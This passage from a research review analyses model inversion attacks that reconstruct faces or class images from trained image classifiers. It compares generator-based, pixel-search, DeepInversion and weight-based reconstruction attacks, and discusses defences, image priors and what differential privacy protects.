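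Their next attack borrows from DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture. The attack optimises a coarse version of the image first and then finer ones, which acts as a crude prior in favour of large shapes. This greatly improved the results on the standard networks but hardly changed those on the adversarially trained one, which had less noise to suppress. Pictures from the standard ResNet were still full of repeated parts, such as several wheels or sets of antlers.

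For the remaining attack, they trained a generator to satisfy both the target network and a discriminator trained on real CIFAR-10 validation images. Against a network with standard training, the generator learned to make images typical of the validation set and add a little noise that fooled the target, so the images revealed little about the private data. The paper describes this failure only for standard training, so it does not show how much adversarial training would have helped the generator. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by training their generator first and then searching only its latent vectors.

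The comparison of the two ResNets is limited because Mejia and colleagues judged the pictures mainly by eye, and the difference in pixel distance is only about 15%. They also trained the adversarial network for twice as many passes, and it fitted its training images more closely, so greater memorisation may have contributed to the difference. The classes are kinds of objects rather than people. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that pixel search on a deep network must return noise unless the attacker supplies an image prior.

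### Real patterns or quirks of one network?

Whether the invisible patterns are real features of the data is a separate question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their usefulness, reasoning that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The repeated wheels and antlers from the standard ResNet fit that suggestion better than the idea that visible and invisible patterns are fully separate.

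Some adversarial examples may also use no features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility.

Bugs are a plausible source of the classic attack's noise. If the noise consisted of patterns from the private photographs, another network trained on those photographs should often recognise it. Ilyas and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why many adversarial examples fool several networks. But in a 2019 test by Zhang and colleagues, an evaluation classifier trained to identify the same people matched none of the classic attack's faces to the right person, even when the target network had the same design as the classifier. This evidence is not conclusive, because the classifier had first been trained on a different face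 collection and may respond differently to a pattern with no face underneath.

Adversarial training suppresses bugs as well as non-robust features, since it penalises the network whenever a small change to the image alters its answer. Mejia and colleagues' result therefore supports the broad claim that a network's sensitivity to invisible patterns ruins pixel search, but it does not show that those patterns would help classify new photographs.

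### Leakage does not track memorisation

Another version of this view is that the network leaks because it retains too much information about its training images. Several defences rest on this idea. MID limits how much information about the image reaches the network's last layers, and BiDO penalises a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC between the training images and the outputs of the network's internal blocks. TL-DMI leaves the early layers unchanged when the network is trained on private data.

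In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer tested this idea with generative attacks on face recognisers. The table shows their results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, attacked with Plug and Play and evaluated with Inception-v3. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that a network still classifies correctly after an adversary changes each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.0005.

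| Training method | Test accuracy | HSIC, second block | HSIC, last block | Robust accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 72.3 | 72.7 | 90% | 88% |
| MID | 95.0% | 72.6 | 62.0 | 77% | 39% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 73.7 | 73.6 | 85% | 78% |
| BiDO, retuned | 94.0% | 1.3 | 71.8 | – | 82% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 72.5 | 72.6 | 0% | 19% |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by 69 percentage points with almost no change in HSIC. BiDO did not lower HSIC at its usual settings. When Torp and colleagues retuned it so that HSIC fell sharply in the earlier blocks, the network leaked slightly more than it had with the usual settings.

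This shows that HSIC is a poor guide to leakage, but it is weaker evidence about information itself. All the information the last block receives about an image passes through the second block, so the last block can't contain more of it than the second does. Yet in the retuned network, HSIC rises from 1.3 in the second block to 71.8 in the last, so it evidently measures something other than the amount of information.

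In a second experiment, Torp and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each one. A ResNet-152 reached 99.6% accuracy on the shuffled training set but 0.1% on new photographs. The attack failed on this network. The distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training photograph in the class, measured with the face recogniser FaceNet, rose from 0.77 to 1.25.

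Plug and Play would probably have failed whatever the network had memorised, because it looks for a face typical of the class, and a class of random strangers has no typical face. The experiment shows that memorised photographs are not enough for this kind of inversion to work, but an attack designed to recover individual photographs might still find them.

Torp and colleagues also trained a network on images from which they had deleted 97.8% of the pixels, leaving about 1,100 of 50,176. It still classified 91.0% of test photographs correctly. Plug and Play scored 59% against this network and 63% against one trained on whole images and stopped early at a similar test accuracy of 91.7%. Most of each reconstructed face therefore corresponds to pixels that were missing from the network's training images.

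Those pixels most likely came from the generator, which can fill in the rest of a face using what it has learned from public face images. Torp and colleagues give the same explanation. The experiment is evidence against memorised pixels as the cause of leakage, but it is also some of the best evidence that the image prior matters.

### Training for invisible patterns

Torp and colleagues' own explanation is that successful defences make networks rely more on non-robust features, which are useful for classification but poor material for a picture. In the table, the defended networks with the lowest robust accuracy also leak the least. To test whether the relationship is causal, they reversed adversarial training. Their method, anti-adversarial training or AT-AT, minimises

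E[L(x, y) + λ · min_δ L(x + δ, y′)]

where y′ is a randomly chosen wrong class. For a photograph of Anna, the trainer might choose Ben as the wrong class and find a tiny change that makes the current network answer "Ben". Training then rewards the network for giving that answer, so it learns to let the invisible pattern outweigh the visible face. The first term still rewards it for recognising the unaltered photograph as Anna.

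Ten ResNet-152 networks were trained on FaceScrub, with half assigned at random to AT-AT. Average attack accuracy was 84% on the ordinary networks and 6.5% on the AT-AT networks. The main AT-AT network kept a test accuracy of 93.9%, but a change of at most 0.00001 per pixel, far less than one brightness level, cut its accuracy to 12%. The same change did not affect the ordinary network.

Random assignment makes it very likely that AT-AT caused the drop in leakage. It does not show that AT-AT worked by removing visible features, because the method could also have made the gradients harder to follow. Its alignment score was very low, as we would expect if the gradients were noisy. However, attack accuracy stayed at 6% when Smith, Torp and Breuer later attacked the network with two stronger versions of Plug and Play, so it is less likely that AT-AT merely obstructed the attack's search.

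The strength of the treatment, set by the weight λ, mattered surprisingly little. Attack accuracy was already down to 10% at λ = 0.01, and it was 5 to 7% for weights from 0.04 to 0.15. Even a small incentive to use invisible patterns seems to be enough to weaken the attack.

These tests, which all used a generator, show that a network's features can make a generative attack fail, but only the work of Mejia and colleagues shows what happens when the attacker searches pixels without a generator.

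### Predicting leakage from robustness

If features determine leakage, it should be possible to predict how well an attack will do without running it. Torp and colleagues fitted an equation to 18 networks, both undefended and trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

log-odds of a successful reconstruction = β₀ + β₁A + β₂R₁ + β₃R₂ + β₄R₃

A is test accuracy, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are robust accuracies for pixel changes of up to 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The equation's pseudo-R² was 0.952, compared with 0.485 for test accuracy alone. Once the equation included the robust accuracies, test accuracy added almost nothing, and Torp and colleagues concluded that robustness was what mattered.

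The equation has five coefficients for 18 networks, so a close fit is less impressive than it looks. R₃ is also nearly the same as test accuracy because the changes it allows are so small. The two differ by less than five percentage points for 15 of the 18 networks, so test accuracy may add little to what R₃ already provides.

Torp and colleagues did not expect the equation to cover defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients, and at first it didn't. When Smith, Torp and Breuer applied the published coefficients to 32 other networks, the pseudo-R² fell to 0.317. Adversarially trained networks leaked much less than the equation predicted from their robustness, and NegLS, the defence that makes a network overconfident, seemed to provide privacy without a matching loss of robustness.

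The researchers suspected that the standard test missed some of the leakage. They refitted the equation on 16 networks, using the original defences, and predicted the other 32 under four kinds of evaluation. These included stronger attacks, which changed the loss function and the learning rate, and an adversarially trained evaluation classifier.

| Evaluation | Pseudo-R², 16 fitted networks | Pseudo-R², 32 other networks | Typical error on the others |
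|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack and judge | 0.818 | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Stronger attacks | 0.736 | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Robust judge | 0.730 | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Both | 0.672 | 0.740 | 16 points |

Better evaluation improved the predictions, and none of the 32 networks had influenced the fit. But the largest single gain, from 0.317 to 0.598, came from refitting the coefficients on a somewhat different set of networks, before any change to the attack or the judge. This suggests that the original coefficients were too closely tied to the first 18 networks.

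The new coefficients also weaken the claim that test accuracy hardly matters. With the stronger attacks and the standard judge, test accuracy has the largest coefficient, at 11.0, and the coefficient of R₃ is negative. Because the two predictors overlap so much, neither coefficient means much by itself. The regression supports using robustness as a rough guide to how much a generative attack will recover, with typical errors of about 16 percentage points, but it does not cleanly separate robustness from accuracy.

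### Does greater accuracy mean greater exposure?

Zhang and colleagues had given a simpler answer in 2019, that more predictive networks leak more information. By their theorem, the greater a network's predictive power, the closer an ideal attacker comes to the true distribution of a person's photographs. The full version of the theorem also covers an attacker who already knows part of the image.

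The proof starts from the distribution that Bayes' rule gives the attacker:

p_f(x|y) = p_f(y|x) p(x) / p_f(y)

Comparing two models cancels the prior p(x), which is the same for both, and leaves only the difference in their predictive power. The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker has a good estimate of p(x), which Zhang and colleagues propose to learn from public images. With a bad estimate, p_f(y) becomes an average over the wrong images, and the more predictive model may not be more vulnerable to the attack. The theorem therefore has little relevance to the classic attack, which uses no such estimate.

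The formula also shows how much the reconstruction depends on the prior. No score can exceed 1, so p_f(y|x)/p_f(y) is at most 1/p_f(y). In a recogniser of 1,000 people with equal average scores, p_f(y) is 1/1,000, so the model can make a face at most 1,000 times more probable than it was under the prior. The prior has to supply everything else about the face's appearance.

Zhang and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments that varied how predictive their networks were. They changed the number of training images per person and added dropout or batch normalisation, two common training techniques. Across several network designs, more predictive networks were generally easier to attack. An earlier analysis by other researchers had linked inversion to overfitting instead, but it assumed the attacker already knew the overall data distribution and wanted the details of one training record.

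Some of the later findings fit the theorem well. The network with shuffled labels had almost no predictive power on new photographs, and the attack on it failed. The network trained on 2.2% of the pixels leaked about as much as a network of similar accuracy trained on whole images.

Other results do not fit if test accuracy is used to measure predictive power. IF-GMI, which also adjusts values inside the generator, scored 86% and 89% on those two networks but only 42% on a TL-DMI network with 91.1% test accuracy. The AT-AT network was more accurate than all three, yet Plug and Play scored 6% against it. The adversarially trained network of Mejia and colleagues was less accurate than the standard ones but gave clearer pictures.

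These results don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes an attacker with a better prior than any real attacker has. For example, a generator can produce a stranger's face with an invisible pattern that makes an AT-AT network classify it as Anna. A perfect prior would rule that image out, since real photographs with the pattern would nearly always show Anna, but a real generator does not model invisible detail so precisely. The results do contradict the practical conclusion of Zhang and colleagues that highly predictive models are unavoidably vulnerable. At least against the attacks tried so far, a network can stay accurate and leak little, though it becomes much less robust.

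### What the three views predict

The explanations overlap, but their strict forms imply different results when only the target network or only the attacker's prior changes. The pixel search of Mejia and colleagues contradicts the strict prior view, because changing the network was enough to produce recognisable pictures. The success of generative attacks on ordinary networks is equally hard to reconcile with the strict feature view. Those networks must also have learned many visible features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, and a better prior lets the attacker recover them.

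| Explanation | If only the network changes | If only the prior changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image prior | Pixel search still returns noise on deep networks; generative attacks recover more from more predictive ones | A better prior recovers more from the same network |
| Noisy gradients | Pixel search improves when gradients lie closer to the image manifold; generative attacks improve less | A generator helps if its tangent space keeps the useful part of the gradient |
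| The network's features | Both attacks recover more from networks that rely on robust features | A better prior helps only as far as the network has learned visible features |

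## Can a deep network be inverted without a trained generator?

A generator is only one source of prior knowledge, and tests with weaker sources help separate the three explanations. If pixel search fails because it lacks an image prior, a simple prior should help a little and a richer one should help more. If the network's features determine whether inversion works, an attacker should be able to invert some networks without a generator. Researchers have tried both approaches, though mostly on object classes rather than people. Attacks that use a network's weights instead of its scores have recovered individual training images, but researchers dispute how much these attacks depend on prior knowledge.

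### Statistics stored inside the network

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, inverted ordinary deep classifiers by pixel search, using a prior taken from the network itself. Their method, DeepInversion, relies on batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks of the time used. During training, a batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel (the output of one convolutional filter) using that channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances for use after training, so anyone who has the network's parameters has these averages too.

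DeepInversion starts from random noise and changes the pixels of a whole batch of images to minimise

L(f(x), y) + a · TV(x) + b · ‖x‖ + c · Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ )

L is low when the network assigns the images to the chosen classes. TV, the total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and ‖x‖ penalizes large pixel values. In the last term, μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the channel means and variances that the candidate images produce in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the corresponding averages stored in that layer. The weights a, b and c set the relative strength of the terms.

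Suppose one channel responds to sharp edges and its mean over the training photographs was 0.2. Static has sharp edges everywhere and might push the mean to 0.9. The last term penalizes such an image, no matter how high its class score is.

Yin and colleagues measured how much information the images contained by training a new network on them alone to imitate the inverted network. The inverted network, a ResNet-34, classified 95.4% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. The new network reached 13.6% when the images were made with only the class loss, where guessing gives 10%. Adding the smoothness and size terms raised this to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%. The target and the search method stayed the same, so the gains came from the prior, as the prior view predicts.

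They also inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ran the resulting images through other networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often each network assigned an image to the intended class.

| Network judging the images | With stored statistics | Smoothness terms only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 80% | 7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 91% | 14% |
| Inception-v3 | 93% | 28% |
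| ResNet-18 | 94% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 (the target) | 100% | 100% |

The target network gave every image a high score, so the score could not separate good images from bad ones. The images made with stored statistics show recognisable bears, volcanoes and cheeseburgers, but their backgrounds are simple, with plain green for grass and blue for ocean. These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the result is also evidence against the strict feature view.

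The stored statistics summarise the training data, so the attacker gets the prior from the target model itself and needs no public images, unlike an attack that uses a generator trained on other people's faces. A company that releases such a network releases the prior with it. The summary is coarse, though, because a ResNet-50 stores about 53,000 of these statistics, fewer than the 150,528 colour values in a single input image, and each one covers all classes together.

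In a face recogniser, the averages would describe faces in general, so the person's identity would still have to come from the class score. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because Yin and colleagues tested only object classes, and published scores for recovering individual people with this method are hard to find. Recovering a person is harder than recovering a class such as "bear", which any bear would satisfy, because the image has to resemble one particular person among many similar faces.

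*Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (2020) reports recognisable faces "with no prior knowledge", but its attacker starts from a feature vector, the list of numbers that a face recogniser computes from a photograph, which gives much more specific information than a name.

### Pictures from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, changed the network instead of the prior. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet, then solved

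minimise L(f(x), y) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ 40

where x₀ is a starting image. The search took 60 gradient steps and used no smoothness term, stored statistics or generator. It produced varied and fairly realistic pictures of the chosen classes, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate.

The robust classifier's pictures beat the BigGAN generator's on Inception Score, 259 to 233. This score is high when a separate classifier assigns the images confidently to many different classes. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and should be low, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures differ because the robust classifier's pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, including the one behind the Inception Score.

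The method's starting images also act as a prior. Santurkar and colleagues drew each one from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real images in the chosen class, so it already had roughly the right colours and layout. A privacy attacker has no private photographs from which to calculate that mean and covariance.

But the starting point cannot explain the whole result. Robust classifiers also turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into realistic images, and photographs of one class into images resembling another. Mejia and colleagues had likewise recovered recognisable objects from an adversarially trained network, starting from a plain grey image. This evidence supports the feature view's prediction that some deep networks can be inverted without a generator, at least for object classes.

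The search can recover only what the network learned for its task. One robust network, trained to tell horses from zebras, appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and attempts to turn zebras into horses failed. Similarly, inverting a face recogniser that relied on hairstyles or backgrounds might reveal those and little of the face.

### Working backwards from the weights

The searches described so far look for an image typical of a class by maximising a score. The attack in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* tries to recover the training records by looking for a set of images that would explain the values of the network's weights.

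The attack depends on a mathematical result about long training. Take a network with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and write Φ(θ; x) for its output on image x, where θ is the list of all its weights. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the weights keep growing but their proportions settle down. In the limit, and up to an overall scale, they satisfy

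θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

with every λ_i at least zero. Here ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i) is the list of rates at which the output for training image x_i changes with each weight. The weights are thus a sum with one term per training image. Only images on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently, have a λ_i above zero, so the other images leave no trace in the equation.

This equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the weights must meet if they are the smallest that give every training image an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The result assumes infinitely small training steps and a ReLU network in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Residual connections, which carry signals past some layers in networks such as ResNet-152, generally break the second assumption.

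Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gives a similar equation more directly. Training then minimises the sum of the losses ℓ_i plus (c/2)‖θ‖². At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

c θ = −Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)

where ℓ′_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for image i.

To run the attack, the attacker fills a set of candidate images with random noise, assigns each label to half of them, and adjusts all the pixels and all the λ_i together to minimise

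‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i)‖² + 5 Σ_i max(−λ_i, 0) + L_prior

The middle term penalizes negative values of λ_i. L_prior penalizes pixel values outside the permitted range and is the only explicit image prior.

Each weight supplies one equation, so a large network gives the attacker many equations. The main test used 500 CIFAR-10 images, with about 1.5 million unknown pixel values, and a fully connected network with about 4.1 million weights. The network had trained for a million passes through the images to tell animals from vehicles. The attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy images that closely match particular training images. The weights of such a network can therefore hold information about individual images even when classic inversion produces only blurry results. In a toy test with 20 training points in two dimensions, classic inversion found 7, and the new attack, run without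 L_prior, found all 20.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim et al., 2023) extended the attack to more than two classes. From networks trained on 500 images each, the researchers obtained 101 good reconstructions with ten classes and 40 with two. Recovery was easier with more classes and fewer images in each, and face recognisers are often trained on data of this kind. With weight decay, the attack also worked on a network with one convolutional layer, where the 2022 version had failed. The attack still recovered some images from a training set of 5,000. But the networks had only a few layers and no residual connections, and the researchers had trained them for a very long time without the usual random crops and flips.

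The counts also overstate what a real attacker would get. Many candidates end up as noise, and the researchers found the successes by comparing candidates with the true training images. They then averaged the candidates closest to each training image. An attacker without those images can't do either step.

Work on the method continues. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have tried such attacks on real-world models that they trained by adapting existing networks.

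### Different data, same weights

An attack can also fail because different training sets can produce the same model. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, gives a simple example. Fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives f(x) = x, and so does fitting one to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Nobody can tell from the line which pair the owner used.

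Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the KKT equation leaves a similar ambiguity. An image's activation pattern is the list of hidden units that it switches on. For all images with the same pattern, ∇_θ Φ has the form Ax + c, with the same A and c. The merging lemma follows from a line of algebra:

λ₁(Ax₁ + c) + λ₂(Ax₂ + c) = (λ₁ + λ₂)(Ax̄ + c)

where x̄ is the average of x₁ and x₂, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. Two images with the same label and pattern can therefore give way to a single blend. In the toy example with Anna, her two photographs differed only in the glare on her glasses. If they had the same pattern and equal values of λ, one photograph with the glare at half strength would satisfy the equation just as well.

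The splitting lemma reverses this by replacing an image x with two images, x + αν and x − βν, where ν is any direction and α and β are positive distances. The first gets β/(α + β) of the original λ and the second gets the rest, so their weighted average is still x. Both must keep the label and activation pattern of x, which normally limits how large α and β can be.

That limit can disappear when an image moves in a direction perpendicular to all the training images. In a network that satisfies the equation, the pixel weights of every first-layer unit are a weighted sum of training images, so such a move changes no unit's input and the activation pattern stays the same at any distance. Refael and colleagues' main theorem applies this to two-layer networks whose training images do not span the pixel space. It shows that for any distance r, some other data set also satisfies the equation exactly.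 The images in that data set all lie on the margin, and each is more than r away from every real one. A perpendicular direction always exists when there are fewer training images than pixel values, as with 500 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each.

A very weak prior, such as a limit on pixel values, rules out the most extreme of these alternatives, because moving an image far enough in any direction pushes some pixels out of range. It cannot rule out the blends, because the average of two valid images also stays within range. Ruling out the blends requires some knowledge of what photographs look like. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that in some settings the equations may not identify the true images, particularly when the prior is weak.

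Refael and colleagues also conclude that more thorough training makes a network less vulnerable, because images can split further as the weights come closer to satisfying the equation. In the 2022 experiments, however, longer training improved the reconstructions. These findings are compatible because a search from a well-chosen starting point, as in the experiments, can reach a good reconstruction even though the theorem shows that other solutions exist.

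To test the attack with less prior knowledge, Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 and started the attack from spheres of various radii. Every run ended with nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions were further from the training points when the starting radius was further from 1. The starting scale therefore acts as a prior too. An exact solution would have a value of zero, so none of these runs reached the alternative exact solutions in the theorem.

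The other experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a constant unknown to the attacker added to every pixel value. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague traces of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Refael and colleagues did not retrain the network on the shifted images. They took the three-layer network from the 2022 work and changed its first-layer biases so that each shifted image gave the same output as the original. They treat this as equivalent to retraining, but the KKT equation also ties the weights to the pixel values. For each first-layer unit, with weights w and bias b, it requires

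w = Σ_i c_i x_i and b = Σ_i c_i

where c_i combines the other factors for image i. Adding a shift u to every image adds b · u to the first sum, yet the adjusted network still has the old w. In general, the shifted images no longer satisfy the equation that the attack tries to solve. The attack could have failed for that reason, whatever the attacker knew about the images.

The theorem does not depend on this experiment, but it covers only two-layer networks and an attack on training records, so it does not explain why a search for a high class score returns noise. Still, both problems have the structure described in the Bayesian argument, since many images meet the attacker's condition and the attacker can choose among them only with prior knowledge.

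### What counts as a prior

"Without a generator" therefore does not mean "without a prior". The usual priors can be ranked by how much they rule out.

| Prior, weakest first | What it rules out | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel range | Brightness values that no image can have | The image format |
| Smoothness | Static and other abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | General experience of photographs |
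| Stored statistics | Images that produce unusual averages inside the network | The private data, through the target model |
| Learned generator | Most images unlike those it was trained on | Usually public images |

How strong a prior the attacker needs depends on the network. If the network was adversarially trained, limiting pixels to their valid range can be enough, at least for object classes. On ordinary deep networks, a smoothness prior helped only modestly, while matching the statistics stored in the network helped much more. Successful attacks on individual faces have used a learned prior, such as a GAN or a diffusion model.

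A stronger prior does not guarantee a more useful result. Yin and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks on synthetic images alone. The network trained on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 64.0% for the one trained on 215,000 BigGAN images. BigGAN had learned from ImageNet photographs, but only DeepInversion fitted each image to the target network.

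## What a reconstruction reveals about people in the training data

A stronger prior makes reconstructions more convincing, but a generator can also produce a convincing face that matches no particular person. A reconstructed face is a leak only if the details that identify the person came from the target network. Many networks sort images into diseases or objects instead of people, and a reconstruction of a typical truck doesn't expose anyone.

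### What the generator supplies by itself

Zhang and colleagues ran the generator alone as a control, which separates its contribution from the network's. The generator alone scored 0% from scratch and 34% from a photograph with the centre masked. The full attack scored 78 to 82% with the same mask, so using the network added 44 to 48 percentage points. The gain in pixel accuracy was more modest, with the full attack's mean squared error about 35 to 40% lower than the generator's.

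The same control shows which visible attributes leaked from the network. A separate classifier checked each reconstruction for six attributes, and the table gives the share of reconstructions that matched the targeted person on each one.

| Attribute | Classic, no photograph | Generator only, no photograph | Full attack, no photograph | Classic, centre mask | Generator only, centre mask | Full attack, centre mask |
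|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 47% | 51% | 74% | 78% | 75% | 95% |
| Glasses | 63% | 78% | 90% | 67% | 79% | 94% |
| Moustache | 74% | 70% | 88% | 75% | 77% | 92% |
| Blond hair | 55% | 64% | 78% | 70% | 76% | 94% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 65% | 65% | 76% | 44% | 56% | 79% |
| Youth | 51% | 61% | 70% | 84% | 84% | 97% |

The 90% for glasses overstates the leak, because the generator alone scored 78% without any information about the target. The network added only 12 points on glasses, compared with 23 on sex, where the generator alone was at chance. Zhang and colleagues describe these attributes as roughly balanced in the data, in which case blind guessing should score about 50%. The generator probably scored 78% on glasses because most of the targets did not wear them and it rarely generated faces with them.

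*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) applies the same standard to attacks that infer a missing entry in a personal record. It compares an attacker who has the model with one who knows only the general population, and finds that many attacks do worse than always guessing the most common value. Without a photograph, the classic attack on faces does little better. It beat the generator on only one of six attributes, moustaches, while the full attack beat the generator on all six.

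### Why the public photographs must show other people

No one appeared in both the public and private photographs in these tests. If the generator had trained on pictures of the target, it could have learned her face directly, and the attacker would only have had to pick it out. Instead, the generator can learn only what faces share, and any detail specific to the target has to come from the network under attack (or from the masked photograph, if the attacker has one). The comparison with the classic attack is also fair, because the generative attacker's extra data contain no pictures of the target.

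The two sets share no identities, but they could still contain lookalikes. Both came from the same collection of celebrity portraits, so the network may only have steered the search to a stranger of the right sex, age and hair colour. The generator would then have made up the remaining details, and a viewer could not tell which details to trust. The experiment with networks trained on about 2% of the pixels suggested that a generator can supply a large part of a face.

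As noted earlier, a score from a recogniser of 1,000 people can raise a face's probability by at most a factor of 1,000. That is about ten bits of information, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. This limit applies to an ideal attacker who treats the score as a probability. Attacks that push the raw logits higher may extract more.

The control also cannot show whether the network revealed anything about the specific photographs it was trained on. The attacker might have reconstructed much the same face from a network trained on thirty other pictures of the same woman.

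### A person or a class

Shokri and colleagues objected in 2016 that model inversion works the same way whether or not a given record was in the training data. They wrote that its output is an average of features that "at best can characterize an entire output class". In the warfarin study, for example, the link between genes and dose holds for every patient, including those who never took part.

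For a fuller argument, they refer to the 2016 blog post "Statistical inference considered harmful" by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. A tweet from pennmkse credits McSherry with distinguishing "your secrets" from "secrets about you". Your secrets can come out only if someone uses your data, whereas others can infer secrets about you from data about other people.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, illustrate the point with smoking. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a Mr S smokes can infer that his risk is raised. The studies did not violate his privacy, and to say they did would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". Bun and colleagues wrote the paper in response to researchers who had used US census data to predict voters' ethnicity from names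 and addresses. Those predictions were as accurate with privacy-protected data as with the older data. Bun and colleagues note that the prediction for a person changes if they move across the country, so it describes a relationship in the population and not the individual.

This argument is persuasive for many of the networks that researchers have inverted. For instance, the chest X-ray network's classes were diseases, and a typical X-ray of a disease is useful medical knowledge that need not resemble any patient's X-ray. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same objection to calling such results a breach of the training data's privacy, except in cases of extreme overfitting where the training sample makes up the whole class.

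A face recogniser is different because each class is a person. Shokri and colleagues accept that an average of one person's photographs is recognisable, but stress that it is not a specific training image. The smoking test gives the opposite result for faces, because researchers could have learned that smoking causes cancer without Mr S's records, but a network cannot learn what Anna looks like without photographs of her. By the critics' own standard, reconstructing her face reveals private information about her, even if the attacker never recovers an actual photograph.

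| What the class contains | What the reconstruction shows | If one image had been left out | If all of one person's images had been left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many photographs of one employee | The employee's usual appearance | Almost the same result | Nothing about that employee |
| X-rays of many patients with one disease | Typical signs of the disease | Almost the same result | Almost the same result |
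| One X-ray of a single patient | Possibly that patient's X-ray | No such class | No such class |

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit the description of their reconstructed faces as class representatives. In the judge's feature space, the reconstructions were on average closer to the centre of the person's photographs than to the nearest single photograph. An exact copy of a photograph would be at distance zero from it. Zhou and colleagues likewise list the output of this attack as a class or identity prototype.

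One way to isolate what a model reveals about its training records is to subtract what it reveals about everybody. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) measure an attack's advantage as its accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on the general population. By this measure, the leak was small in the original warfarin study, which Fredrikson led. For a face recogniser, the result depends on which photographs are used for comparison. If the model was trained on photographs of Anna, the difference would be small for other photographs of her, because they show the same face, but large for photographs of strangers.

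An owner may also want to keep a class secret even when it exposes no individual. Wynne describes an attacker who recovers pictures of cats and dogs, none of them in the training set, and still learns what kind of data the owner used. That could matter to a company with a confidential product, though it is a different harm from revealing a person's face.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a model would have come out much the same if one record in its training data had been different. Training has to be random for this to make sense, so the guarantee concerns the probability of each possible model. As Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) state it in *Picture the Epsilon*, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

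Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every pair of neighbouring data sets D₀ and D₁, which usually means sets that differ in one record. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. With ε = 10, it can raise it by a factor of 22,000.

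The standard method for training neural networks privately comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). At each step, the trainer computes a gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum. The length limit keeps any single example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect it still has.

Suppose an employer trains a network this way on thirty photographs of Anna. An attacker can learn little about whether one particular holiday snap was among them, but the network still learns her face from the other twenty-nine, as a useful recogniser must. The guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows. Ignoring δ, ε for k records is k times ε for one, so ε = 0.1 per photograph becomes 3 for all thirty, which allows the probability of any result to change by a factor of about 20.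 At ε = 1 per photograph, the factor is about ten trillion, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

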